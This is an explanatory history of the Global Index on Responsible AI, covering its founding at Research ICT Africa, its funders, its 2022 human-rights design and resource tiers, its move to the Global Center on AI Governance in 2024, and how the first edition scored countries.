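# The Global Index on Responsible AI: its origins at Research ICT Africa and its move to the Global Center on AI Governance

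## How the index began at Research ICT Africa, 2021 to 2023

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks countries by what their governments, universities, companies and civil-society groups do to make artificial intelligence respect human rights. To build this composite index, researchers collect many indicators for each country, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them into a single score. A single score makes countries easy to compare, but the ranking depends partly on which indicators the makers chose and how heavily they weighted each one. "Responsible AI" is a broad term. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the report of the first edition, defined it as the design, development, deployment and governance of AI in ways that protect human rights and keep to the principles of AI ethics.

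The index began at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. Its principal investigator was Rachel Adams, who trained in literature, human-rights law and philosophy. According to a profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, Adams was the think tank's Principal Researcher and also led a second project, the African Observatory on Responsible AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported both projects and was the main funder of the index. IDRC is a Crown (state-owned) corporation set up by Canada's Parliament in 1970, according to its *Call for concept notes* (2025).

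### The announcement of December 2021

Research ICT Africa presented the project on 8 December 2021 in a 90-minute panel alongside the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting that US President Joe Biden hosted. The trade publication Freight News reported in *New index measures responsible use of AI* that Adams launched the index with Buti Manamela, South Africa's deputy minister for higher education, science and innovation.

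At that point the organisers had a plan but no data. In its notice for the event, *Responsible AI @ Summit4Democracy* (2021), Research ICT Africa committed to measuring progress in over 100 countries from a human-rights perspective and to giving governments, civil society and researchers evidence they could act on. The day before the panel, Adams and Alison Gillwald, the think tank's executive director, gave more detail in *Artificial intelligence carries a huge upside*, an article in The Conversation. They planned an international network of independent researchers to assess how far each country applied the principles of responsible AI, and they offered the public a say in the design.

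Gillwald called Research ICT Africa the "home" of the index. In a statement quoted by Freight News, she described the role as "a very humbling but exciting opportunity to provide a distinctly global south perspective". The Global South here broadly means Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and developing Asia. The location mattered to the case for the project because Gillwald and Adams had argued in The Conversation that most existing initiatives on "ethical" or "responsible" AI came from the global North, gave the South only a small role and offered technical solutions to social and political problems. If they were right, running an index from Cape Town would help correct the imbalance.

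### Whose initiative it was

The announcements of late 2021 differ on whose idea the index was. On 30 November, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a research programme that IDRC runs with other donors, published an invitation to the panel, *Moving from Principles to Practice in Responsible AI around the world* (2021). The invitation introduced the index as a new initiative of the Data for Development Network (D4D), in collaboration with Research ICT Africa. In its own notice, Research ICT Africa put itself first and the network second.

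The two notices conflict less than they seem to, because AI4D stated whose initiative the index was and Research ICT Africa stated who would announce it. Freight News, drawing on Gillwald's statement, described the index in a way that fits both notices, as an initiative by D4D led by Research ICT Africa with regional and international partners. Research ICT Africa also claimed the leading role in its own news item of 30 November, which its website lists under a headline about leading a 100-country assessment. Gillwald and Adams wrote that the think tank and the network led the index jointly.

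D4D probably initiated the index and Research ICT Africa ran it. D4D had some background in this kind of work. *How does data impact responsible AI?*, an account of a webinar that the Datasphere Initiative, a data-governance organisation, held with D4D, credits the network with the Global Data Barometer, which tracks the availability of data across countries. D4D's contribution to the index after 2021 is harder to establish. It helped to organise that webinar, where the speakers discussed the coming index, and some partners still named it as a co-owner in 2023. However, Canada's foreign ministry named only Research ICT Africa as leader, and Adams and colleagues did not include D4D among the sixteen collaborating organisations they listed in the first edition.

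### Two starting dates

The reported launch dates also differ by a year. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI*, IDRC and the foreign ministry launched the index in December 2022, but Adams and Manamela had already launched it by then.

The second date probably comes from the index's funding. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* records grant 110124, worth CAD 2,998,974 over 27 months, which IDRC and Global Affairs Canada funded jointly. AI4D's timeline lists a CAD 3 million partnership between the same two bodies, for the same index, in 2022. The sums match closely enough that this must be the same grant.

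A December 2022 start for the funded project fits the grant's length of 27 months. The grant would then have run to about March 2025, long enough to cover the release of the first edition in June 2024 and the contract of at least one partner organisation, which ran to the end of 2024. Had the grant started with the panel in December 2021, it would have ended in March 2024, before the edition it was supposed to produce came out. The December 2022 date is an inference from this arithmetic, and a start a month or two earlier would fit about as well.

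The project had support in its first year. Both 2021 notices named IDRC, and Freight News was already calling the index IDRC-funded. Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance, which now runs the index, in early 2024. In its annual report, the Center counted three years of joint work before the launch in June 2024, which would put the start in mid-2021. The index was publicly announced in December 2021 and most likely received its main grant a year later. Global Affairs Canada dated the index from when its own funding began.

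IDRC intended the CAD 3 million grant to fund both the first edition of the index, covering over 120 countries, and a small-grants programme, so the figure is not the cost of the index alone. The small grants, mainly for the Global South, were to support research and practice on rights-based approaches to AI within individual countries.

### From a plan to a research network

The year between the announcement and the grant went largely into design and consultation. In March 2022 Research ICT Africa published Adams's *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI*, which tied the benchmarks to existing human-rights treaties. AI4D had billed the December panel as the start of a consultation on the index. Separately, D4D and the Datasphere Initiative planned a year-long series of webinars on the data governance problems that AI raises. In the first webinar, Adams discussed the index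 and the role of data in AI with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, an AI ethicist at the University of Pretoria; Aubra Anthony of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Carolina Rossini of the Datasphere Initiative. Adams acknowledged that responsible AI means different things in different parts of the world, which complicates scoring every country on one scale. Anthony later reviewed the first edition of the index before publication.

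In November 2022 the Paris Peace Forum, which organises a yearly meeting on global governance, chose the index for its Scale-up Programme, which provided mentorship and support. Research ICT Africa's *The global index on responsible Artificial Intelligence at Ibrahim Governance Weekend* (2023) describes how the programme also took the team to a governance conference in Nairobi in April 2023, where Adams spoke on a panel with the Forum's founder, Justin Vaïsse. In May 2023 the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) included the index in its list of the top 100 AI solutions for the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' development targets for 2030.

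Both selections came before the team had published any scores, so they are evidence of interest in the plan but not much evidence of the quality of the measurement. The IRCAI entry also lists two things the project still lacked, funding and public exposure. The lack of funding is striking if the Canadian grant was by then several months old.

The project developed its system for collecting data during 2023. By the end of its year in the Scale-up Programme, it had a core team, an expert advisory committee, a conceptual framework and a network of 11 regional research hubs, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022). Each hub is an organisation that recruits and supervises the country researchers in one part of the world. The team had also tested its method in ten countries through these hubs.

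One of the hubs, the Institute for Development of Freedom of Information (IDFI) in Georgia, left a fairly full account of the work. It joined in the spring of 2023 and took on twelve countries, listed in IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*: Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Moldova, Ukraine, the five Central Asian republics and Mongolia. From March to June it reviewed the draft method and sent comments to the core team, and from July to September it ran the pilot in Georgia, as IDFI (2023) reported that November. The pilot data covered AI frameworks, government initiatives and the actions of bodies outside government, the same three kinds of evidence that Adams and colleagues later scored for every country in the first edition.

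The terms of the arrangement appear in IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2023). Research ICT Africa gave the hub a budget of USD 54,470 for the eighteen months from July 2023 to December 2024, or about USD 4,500 for each country in its care. In return IDFI was to:

- check that the indicators made sense for the region;
- recruit the national researchers and help to train them;
- oversee their data collection and answer for the quality of the evidence;
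- write a regional analysis and help to publicise the results.

The third duty mattered most because a single researcher assessed each country. If that researcher missed or misread a policy, the hub was the first check on the error. A global team of quality assessors, which Adams and colleagues describe in the first edition, provided another.

IDFI trained its twelve researchers from 23 to 26 October 2023. LIRNEasia, one of the two Asian hubs, notes in *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) that the first edition covers activity from 1 November 2021 to 1 November 2023. IDFI's researchers therefore began work just as the period closed and had to reconstruct two years of policy after the fact.

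### How many countries

The planned coverage grew from over 100 countries to over 120, though the two targets overlapped for a time. Both notices for the December 2021 panel gave the figure as over 100, but Gillwald and Adams were already writing of over 120 just before the event. The higher figure prevailed. IDRC used it for the grant, and the Paris Peace Forum and IDFI were both using it in 2023.

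The stated number of countries rose again in May 2024, after data collection had ended, when the new Center referred to 140 countries in *Launch of a new center on equitable AI governance* (2024). The edition it published the next month covered 138 countries and jurisdictions. The Center's later annual report gives both 138 and "over 140".

### Who paid for the first edition

IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* lists four funders of the first edition: IDRC itself, Global Affairs Canada, the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), and France, through the Paris Peace Forum. The Forum thus channeled funds as well as giving an award, and it also contributed an admiring foreword to the published report. Its praise therefore comes from a supporter of the project.

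In the first edition, Adams and colleagues acknowledged a grant from IDRC, funded partly by the Canadian government, and an additional grant from USAID. The Center also named IDRC and USAID as its backers in its May 2024 release. AI4D mentions USAID's support in connection with the launch at the Global Digital Development Forum in June 2024, but Adams and colleagues acknowledged USAID's support for the work itself.

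The credits had changed a year later in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In the founders' note, Adams and her co-founder Fola Adeleke thanked IDRC, the Government of Canada and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) for the support that made the launch possible. The report's list of funders also includes the FCDO. Neither the note nor the list mentions USAID or France.

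The FCDO became involved through a new partnership with IDRC, which the two announced in 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The enlarged AI4D programme then absorbed the index along with several other IDRC projects. But the FCDO's 2025 review of the programme gives its start date as 15 April 2024, more than five months after the end of the period the researchers were studying and about two months before publication. British money from this programme is therefore very unlikely to have paid for data collection, although it may have helped with the final stages and the launch. The omission of USAID has no comparable explanation, since Adams and Adeleke had both signed the first edition, which lists USAID's grant alongside Canada's.

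## The 2022 design: human rights, responsibility and the Global South

Three months after the announcement, *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, 2022) explained how the index might work. It started from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states of the United Nations agency for education, science and culture adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation gave governments a common set of values, principles and policy areas. In Adams's view, the world still lacked information on how far each country was carrying it out and what stood in the way, and the index would supply that information.

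Adams also planned to take most of the index's content from the Recommendation, turning its principles and policy areas into indicators. She chose it because it was the most widely accepted text of its kind and followed two years of consultation. She named three other sources: the 2018 Toronto Declaration on equality in machine learning, the 2020 Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence, and the feminist principles of AI.

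The index has kept its link to UNESCO. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) matches the second edition's indicators to UNESCO's Recommendation item by item. All ten principles have at least one indicator, but two of the eleven policy areas, health and international cooperation, have none. The first edition did score international cooperation, and most countries did well on it by citing their adoption of the Recommendation, even though the index was supposed to check whether they had implemented it.

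### Why "responsible"

Adams conceded that "ethical", "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI may differ little in practice. She preferred "responsible" because human rights law already assigns responsibilities. An ethical principle such as fairness sets an aim without naming anyone who must achieve it, whereas a right has a holder and someone who owes a duty to that holder. She divided the duties as follows:

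| Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|
| Promote rights | Governments, civil society, businesses |
| Protect rights | Governments, and businesses when they perform a government's human rights duty |
| Respect rights | Governments and businesses |
| Monitor rights | Independent human rights bodies, civil society, academics |
| Claim rights | Individuals and communities |

For AI, this meant that governments should pass suitable laws, monitor the effects of AI on human rights and provide remedies. Companies should respect rights throughout their supply chains, and society should monitor both. Adams thus gave governments a monitoring role that the table leaves to outsiders. Outside monitoring matters most when a government uses AI itself, because the government then has to monitor its own conduct.

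The duties also go beyond avoiding harm. Some rights, such as privacy and free expression, mainly require others not to interfere, while the rights to education and health care require someone to provide them. Adams wanted responsible AI to cover both kinds, so a country could fall short by allowing abuses or by failing to share the benefits of AI.

### Three objections to human rights

Adams herself raised three criticisms of human rights. One is weak enforcement, since much of the system consists of broad, non-binding commitments, and a treaty that a government signs but never writes into national law is often ineffective. She accepted this, although she had called human rights an enforceable framework earlier in the same paper. She replied that AI ethics was in a worse position, with mostly voluntary standards, while seventy years of human rights practice had produced defined duties, case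 law and precedents for balancing one right against another. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* similarly says, in its summary of an earlier debate, that courts already exist to enforce these rights.

That is a good reason to take benchmarks from human rights, but it does not make any government comply. The problem remained in July 2026, when the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reported the results of the second edition. Where a country in the Global South had a framework on one of the index's topics, it was non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in the Global North.

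Adams's second concern was that human rights law traditionally binds governments and has little force over companies. In poorer countries, a multinational may have considerable power over the government that is supposed to regulate it. She cited Facebook's role in the Myanmar genocide as an example of how hard it is to hold a company to account for harm outside its home country. To address this, she said the index would need to consider the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie published in 2011 and which cover supply chains. She added that much more had to be done to compel companies to act responsibly.

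This is the weakest of her replies. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and the published index did not make up for this. Adams and colleagues listed the actions and impacts of big technology companies among the things the first edition did not measure, and the second edition's report also leaves out company conduct. The first edition did count private-sector initiatives on responsible AI as part of each country's non-state activity, so a company's initiatives could raise its country's score, but any harm it did had no direct effect on the score.

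The remaining criticism, from post-colonial and decolonial thought, is that human rights have a distinctly Western history and that granting rights to "humanity" presupposes a view of who counts as human. Adams found this especially relevant to AI, because the field tries to reproduce human intelligence and so has to assume something about what a human is. She responded that the project planned to consult women's rights groups, Indigenous scholars of AI, human rights advocates and people from the Global South, and that its leaders came from the South.

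Consultation can change which harms an index covers, but it does not settle whether human rights are the right standard. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, published later in 2022, addresses that question more directly. It concedes that the origins of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are contested, but argues that human rights, understood as moral claims, have some validity across cultures. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* points instead to the many nations that signed the Declaration. That is a poor answer to a post-colonial critic, since much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. The later treaties are better evidence. Adams counted more than 170 countries that had ratified the international bill of rights, and she noted that the African human rights system gives particular weight to community rights and freedom from domination.

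### A fairness rule for unequal countries

Adams thought it unfair to hold every country to the same benchmarks, as indexes normally do, when countries differ so much in wealth and in their capacity for AI. She looked to human rights law for an alternative. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires each state to advance rights such as housing and social security as far as its available resources allow, a principle known as progressive realisation. These resources include public and private means and international aid, so a government cannot claim to lack resources by pointing to its own budget alone.

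Under the Covenant, states must also meet certain minimum core obligations immediately, whatever their resources. These include access to work for disadvantaged groups and a social security scheme that covers basic needs. Adams proposed to assess whether AI was interfering with these obligations or helping governments to meet them.

She then turned the legal rule into a method of measurement. The index would use several types of indicator, so that a country could get credit for building capacity before results appeared:

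- Input indicators record what is formally in place, such as a data protection law.
- Process indicators record effort, such as investment in data science programmes for women.
- Outcome and impact indicators record what follows, such as the number of AI-related complaints to an independent human rights body.

Outcomes are hard to interpret. In the last example, a rise in complaints could mean either that AI is doing more harm or that people now have somewhere to complain.

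Finally, researchers would assess each country's progress on a scale with separate tiers for low-, middle- and high-resourced countries. Adams did not publish a scoring formula, so the following example is invented. Suppose a poor country and a rich one both require public bodies to assess the risks of an AI system before using it, and appoint a small office to check the assessments. For a low-resourced country, full marks might require only the rule and the office. For a high-resourced country, they might also require a specialist regulator and public reporting. The poor country would then score 100 and the rich one perhaps 50, because the rich country could have done more.

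Adams did not specify the boundaries between the proposed tiers, and a country that grew slightly richer could cross one and lose points without changing any policy. A single ranking would also be hard to interpret. In the example, the poor country scores higher because it makes more effort relative to its means, but its residents have no more protection than those of the rich country.

Progressive realisation also raises a legal difficulty, because it applies to economic and social rights. The companion treaty on civil and political rights, which covers privacy and free expression, makes no similar allowance for limited resources. A poor state may have a good reason to build its AI training programmes slowly, but it has much less of an excuse for using facial recognition against protesters. Adams wanted the index to cover both sets of rights, yet she described the three tiers as a scale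 for responsible AI indicators in general.

### What happened to the tiers

The first edition dropped the resource tiers. Adams and colleagues described a common survey of 1,862 questions for every country, with no separate scale for poorer ones. They instead adjusted for national conditions by multiplying the scores by coefficients built from World Bank and Freedom House data on the rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, control of corruption, and freedoms of expression and association.

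*Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025), which uses the first edition's data, reports that the coefficients had a minimum of 0.25, so even a country with very weak institutions kept at least a quarter of its original score.

For many poor countries, this adjustment has the opposite effect to the 2022 proposal. If the shared measure in the invented example earns both countries 60 points before adjustment, coefficients of 0.5 for the poor country and 0.9 for the rich one give final scores of 30 and 54. The tiers would have put the poor country ahead.

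The coefficients measure institutions and freedoms, though, not wealth, so a poor country with a well-run government could do better on them than a rich autocracy. Using them is also reasonable because a law on AI protects people less where courts are weak or officials are corrupt. The tiers would have measured governments' effort, while the coefficients bring the score closer to the protection people are likely to receive. Both are reasonable to measure, but a country's place in the ranking depends on which is used.

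The first edition only partly kept other elements of the design. It preserved some of the idea behind process indicators by giving credit for government initiatives even where no formal framework existed. It largely left out outcomes, and Kumar and colleagues note that the index mainly records whether frameworks and actions exist and does not directly assess how well they protect human rights. The first edition had a theme on labour protection and the right to work, but no separate test of minimum core obligations.

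The index came to allow for poverty in its commentary instead of its scoring. Adams and colleagues wrote that governments in countries with little AI use could be expected to give AI regulation a low priority, and they offered different advice to countries in different score bands. In his foreword to the second edition's report, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme went further and attributed low implementation scores in developing countries to limits on money, infrastructure, expertise and bargaining power. His explanation is close to Adams's reasoning in 2022, but it does not affect a country's rank.

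The second edition may even count some of these limits against a country, because Adeleke and colleagues added a pillar of "enabling conditions" that includes skills and literacy, cybersecurity, and the affordability of devices. Richer countries can usually provide these more easily.

### The case for leadership from the South

The argument for running the index from the Global South starts with the question of who writes the rules for AI. Linkomies reports in *How is AI being implemented and used globally?* that Adams spoke about this at a meeting at the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in September 2023. Adams called the work of UNESCO and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, valuable but questioned whether it was globally inclusive. She said the OECD's work obviously was not, and that AI development too often rested on Western thinking and values. Adams was a member of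 UNESCO's expert group on implementing the Recommendation. By 2024, she and her colleagues regarded the Recommendation as an exception to the dominance of Europe and North America because UNESCO had consulted so widely.

The second part of the case is missing data. In a 2021 article in The Conversation, Adams and Gillwald argued that people outside the internet and the large social networks do not exist for the data-driven economy. They put most of the world's population in this group, which was an overstatement because more than half of the world was online by then, but the gap was still very large. Measures of AI can have similar gaps. Chatham House (2023) warned that journal citations, a key indicator in several AI indexes, can under-represent research from the Global South. Sending a local researcher to look for evidence in each country, as an index can do, is a sensible response.

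Adams and Gillwald observed that data rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation concentrate on individual rights, especially privacy, which may not be the chief value in more communal societies. Such rules can miss some harms, because a data set can expose a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Adams and Gillwald also wanted rules that give people access to useful data, since penalties for misuse don't help people whom the data leave out.

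Paola Ricaurte, a professor at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, added to the list at the December 2021 launch. Adams reported that she spoke of violence against women, the environmental damage from extracting raw materials for AI, and the working conditions of people who label distressing images to train it. Ricaurte later joined the expert group that advised on the index's second edition. The index now covers laws and policies on several of these subjects, but it still does not count cases of harm.

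Southern leadership therefore had a practical purpose, and Adams described the index as perhaps the first global AI tool led from the Global South. Adams and her team could choose the questions and recruit people who knew the local context, but their influence was limited because they took their main benchmarks from an existing international text and most of their money from Northern governments.

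### One ranking for unlike countries

A team based in Cape Town can still impose a single standard on countries that have little in common. In *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin object even to the term, arguing that it can reinforce the treatment of American and European AI rules as the gold standard. They want work on AI policy to start from particular regions and communities. Ranking more than 130 countries on one scale is almost the opposite of that approach.

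Adams and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, writing that any index is open to cultural and political bias and that theirs had to be broad enough for many different countries yet specific enough to compare them fairly. They no longer used "fair" as Adams had in 2022, when she meant judging each country against its own resources. The tiers had been her main protection against a uniform standard, and the objection is stronger without them.

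In the second edition, European countries took all of the first ten places, and the Global Center on AI Governance reported average scores of 55 for the Global North and 27 for the South. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, attributed about two-thirds of the new enforceable protections since the first edition to the EU's AI Act. A critic could conclude that the index rewards countries for regulating as Europe does, but if the Act does protect people, European countries deserve the credit. We cannot tell from the scores alone which reading is right. The ranking does not simply follow wealth, since Brazil, Chile and Uruguay all scored higher than Canada and the United States.

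## The move to the Global Center on AI Governance in 2024

Research ICT Africa developed the index and began collecting its data. In the first half of 2024 the project moved to the Global Center on AI Governance, a new think tank in Cape Town that Rachel Adams founded with Fola Adeleke, a lawyer who works on data protection, transparency and corporate accountability. The researchers had gathered much of their evidence by then, and the Center published the results soon afterwards.

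### When the Center began

The Center started work a couple of months before its public launch. In the founders' note to the first annual report, Adams and Adeleke wrote that they set out to build it "in early 2024". The report also includes a photograph of the team and its partners in Cape Town in March 2024, and its list of first-year publications runs from that month to February 2025.

The Center was also reporting work under its own name from March. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG experts engaged in key AI policy processes* (2024), it hosted a meeting that month at which African experts discussed the interim report of the United Nations advisory body on AI. In April, Leah Junck, a researcher at the Center, represented it at a regional International Labour Organization forum and presented early findings from the index.

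All of these accounts come from the Center itself, which wrote them later and may have applied its new name to slightly earlier work. But they agree with one another and nothing contradicts them, so March 2024 is the best-supported date for the start of operations.

The date the Global Center on AI Governance was registered as a company is unconfirmed. Its *Terms of Use* give the Center's name as the trading name of African Observatory on Responsible AI NPC, a non-profit company under South African law. An older version, with a 2024 copyright line, spells out "Artificial Intelligence" in the company's name. Neither version gives a registration number or date. The company could have existed for some time before it adopted its trading name.

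The Center published several introductory essays on its website on 13 May, including one by Adams, and issued its launch release on 16 May. AI4D told its network about the Center on 7 June in AI4D Africa's *Introducing the Global Center on AI Governance* (2024). The Center released the first edition of the index on 19 June with the press release *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024). Most readers would therefore have learned of the Center and its best-known product within about five weeks of each other, which helps explain why some later accounts treat them as having started together.

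### What moved from Research ICT Africa

In its launch release, the Global Center on AI Governance said it would house two major initiatives, the index and the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The Observatory studies how AI affects African societies, advises governments on policy and trains researchers. AI4D Africa's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* lists the Observatory's first research priorities: the effects of AI on race, gender and ethnicity; the effects of AI on democracy, particularly elections; and laws to hold governments and companies to account.

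The day after the release, the Center posted a notice headed "A New Home for the African Observatory". In its 2024 terms, the Center also asserts trademark rights over the "Global Index" and "African Observatory" marks on its website.

Adams is the clearest example of someone who moved with the projects. She had led both at Research ICT Africa, where she had also directed the AI4D Africa Just AI Centre, according to a profile from the Africa Policy Research Institute. By May 2024 she was the new Center's chief executive.

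The evidence is less direct for other staff. Adeleke, Mark Gaffley and Samuel Segun joined Adams in writing the Observatory's report on its work from 2021 to 2023, and all three later worked at the Center. They probably worked on the Observatory before the move, but the report came out in 2024, and co-writing it does not show who employed them earlier.

Two smaller projects also appeared first at Research ICT Africa and later at the Center. One is a network of African and Asian policymakers on responsible AI, whose launch Research ICT Africa announced in May 2022. The Center became the network's secretariat in 2025 and said in its first annual report that it was proud to be affiliated with the network "once again", although the Center had not existed when the network began. The earlier connection was through Adams and Gaffley, who had helped conceive the network.

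The other case involves the Gates Foundation. Research ICT Africa announced in *RIA to collaborate with Gates Foundation to strengthen AI research* that it and Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, would advise 48 AI projects funded by the foundation. The Center later reported that the foundation had appointed it to lead a consortium, again including Digital Futures Lab, that helped the 2023 group of grantees write journal articles. The second appointment may have continued the first or been a separate contract.

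By April 2024, Research ICT Africa and the Center were working separately on AI policy. That month, Research ICT Africa still used the "Just AI" label on articles and published its own comments on the UN interim report that the Center had discussed with African experts in March.

The move took place before existing commitments had ended. Research ICT Africa's agreement with the index's Georgian hub ran to the end of 2024, and the main Canadian grant probably lasted into 2025. The Center's launch release does not state whether the new company took over these contracts or Research ICT Africa completed them. The first edition still appeared in June 2024.

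### Accounts that put the Center too early

Some later descriptions imply that the Center is older than it is. Jeremy Werner of the auditing firm BABL AI wrote in *African Observatory on Responsible AI Releases Comprehensive Report on AI Governance* (2024) that the Observatory was "established in 2022 under the Global Center on AI Governance". The year is reasonable, but the Observatory was not established under the Center.

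Records from before 2024 place the Observatory at Research ICT Africa. *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research*, IDRC's article on the first year of its African AI programme (which began in December 2020), names Research ICT Africa as the body implementing the Observatory and Adams as its leader. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, still listed Research ICT Africa as the parent organisation when its editors last changed the entry in August 2023.

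The Observatory's exact starting date is unclear. IDRC's article suggests that the project had funding by about the end of 2021, while the directory lists it as established in 2022. Both can be right if the Observatory opened some months after the grant. An undated project page from the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African public research body, titled *African Observatory on responsible AI*, lists the Observatory under Adams's leadership at the HSRC, so there may also have been another host or partner at the beginning.

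In a post on the day of the first edition's release, LIRNEasia wrote that the Center had initiated the index in 2023. That date is too early for the Center, and Research ICT Africa had already announced the index in December 2021. LIRNEasia was one of the regional hubs, which did much of their early work in 2023, so it may have dated the project from its own involvement.

In its first annual report, the Center wrote that "we established" the Observatory and that "we led and launched" the index. This fairly describes Adams's career, but it is misleading as a history of the organisation because it leaves out more than two years of work at Research ICT Africa.

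### The reasons the Center gives

In the launch release, Adams said that people and governments in the "Majority World", a term close in meaning to the Global South, had too little say in the debate on AI, and that the Center would "level the playing field" by bringing local knowledge to it. Two years later, in the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026*, Adams wrote that the future of AI could not be left to those with the greatest technological power. The Center's mission, as stated in the report, is to reduce the global inequalities that AI makes worse.

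Research ICT Africa had given much the same reasons for doing the work. While it ran the Observatory, the project's stated aim was to make Africa a leading voice in global debates on responsible AI. The mission therefore does not explain why the index and the Observatory needed a new organisation.

Research ICT Africa covers digital policy in general, and its 2024 news covered access to platform data, disinformation and digital public infrastructure, while the Center works only on AI. The Center introduced itself as Africa's first dedicated think tank on AI governance. That claim depends heavily on the word "dedicated", since IDRC had already funded Research ICT Africa and a centre at Strathmore University in Kenya to act as AI policy think tanks for their regions.

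It is not known why the projects left Research ICT Africa. A narrower focus might be a good reason to separate, but neither side gave it as the reason. The launch release and the founders' note do not discuss the departure. Research ICT Africa's news list for April to October 2024 has no notice of the transfer, and the latest items tagged with the Observatory or the index are dated 6 November 2023.

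### Relations between the two think tanks

Some cooperation continued after the move. Adams and colleagues listed Research ICT Africa among the partner organisations in the first edition, and the Spanish translation, *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable 2024*, includes the same credit. The credit is modest for the organisation that had led the project, since Research ICT Africa appears at the end of a list of partners and the recommended citation gives the Center as publisher.

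The Center's list of partners for its first year omits Research ICT Africa, though it includes other organisations from the first edition, such as LIRNEasia in Sri Lanka and the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. The list covers all of the Center's work, so the omission may only mean that the Center and Research ICT Africa had no joint project that year.

Individual researchers from the two organizations still worked together. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) had 25 authors, including seven from the Center and one, Scott Timcke, from Research ICT Africa. One coauthor out of 25 is weak evidence of an institutional partnership, but it is some evidence against a complete break.

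Research ICT Africa changed its own leadership more than a year after the index moved to the Global Center on AI Governance. Alison Gillwald, the founding executive director, handed over to Pria Chetty on 1 July 2025 at the end of a planned transition, according to Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025).

### Who runs and funds the Center

The 2025/2026 annual report still lists Adams as chief executive. Adeleke was already executive director in the spring of 2024 and also leads the Observatory. AI4D's staff profile *Rachel Adams* describes the two as leading the Observatory's second phase together.

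The Center's first annual report lists three directors: Adams, Adeleke and Crain Soudien, a sociologist of education at the University of Cape Town. Adams and Adeleke, the two founders, therefore held a majority on the board that oversees their own work. In its second year the Center, by then a team of 13, added an international advisory board. Advisers, unlike directors, do not normally have the power to overrule or replace the executives.

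IDRC and the FCDO fund both flagship projects. They also fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Center co-leads with the University of Cape Town. IDRC announced the hub in late 2025.

The Center also takes money from technology companies. In the first year, Meta commissioned a study of AI in Africa and three policy briefs, including one on what open-source language models mean for responsible AI on the continent. In the second year, the Center worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and a paper on cloud policy. This matters because the Center judges how well countries govern AI, and both companies have a direct interest in the rules those countries set.

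The Meta study is unlikely to have influenced the decision to leave the conduct of big technology companies out of the first edition, because Research ICT Africa's hubs were reviewing the draft method in spring 2023, about a year before the Center began work. For later editions, the best protection against such influence is that public bodies fund the index itself.

### The second edition's consortium

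The Center announced the second edition on 6 May 2025 and advertised for country researchers that July. AI4D describes the project as run by a consortium of the Center, the East-West Management Institute (a US non-profit) and ten regional research hubs, one fewer than in the first edition. It does not specify how the Center and the Institute divide the work. Adams is again the principal investigator.

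Recruitment seems to have become more centralised. For the first edition, the Georgian hub was responsible for finding researchers for its twelve countries. For the second, the Center ran its own open competition and assembled a network of over 140 researchers, according to one passage, or more than 150, according to another. An open call can reach good candidates whom a hub does not know, although a hub may be better at judging whether someone understands a particular country. The network gathered more than 100,000 data points, and the Center planned to release the second edition in July 2026, alongside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI.

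The balance of public funding had also shifted. Canada's government and IDRC had provided the main grant for the first edition. The second came under the enlarged AI4D programme, a five-year partnership worth £63.6 million, of which £53 million, or about five-sixths, comes from Britain's FCDO. The total covers projects across Africa and Asia, so these figures don't show what the index costs or Britain's exact share of that cost.

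## The 2024 first edition beside other measures of national AI policy

Adams and colleagues intended the first edition to supply the worldwide data that Adams had found missing in 2022. It addressed five questions: the global state of responsible AI, what countries had done about their commitments, regional trends, the main gaps in capacity, and what responsible AI does and should involve in different regions. A ranking is poorly suited to the last question because it applies one definition everywhere.

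The team made its country data free for researchers and hoped that campaigners would use the evidence to press their governments. It also gave governments advice based on their scores. It planned six more annual editions so that users could track responsible AI alongside the Sustainable Development Goals until 2030.

The team chose countries based on where it had partners and could recruit qualified researchers. Governments had no say in the choice, so none could avoid a bad score by declining to take part. But this method left Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Russia and Turkey out of the ranking.

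### How the score works

The index divides responsible AI into 19 thematic areas, grouped in three dimensions:

- Responsible AI governance has nine areas, including national AI policy, impact assessments, public procurement, safety, and access to a remedy for harm.
- Human rights and AI has seven, including privacy, gender equality, children's rights, labour protection, and cultural and linguistic diversity.
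- Responsible AI capacities has three: competition authorities, public-sector skills and international cooperation.

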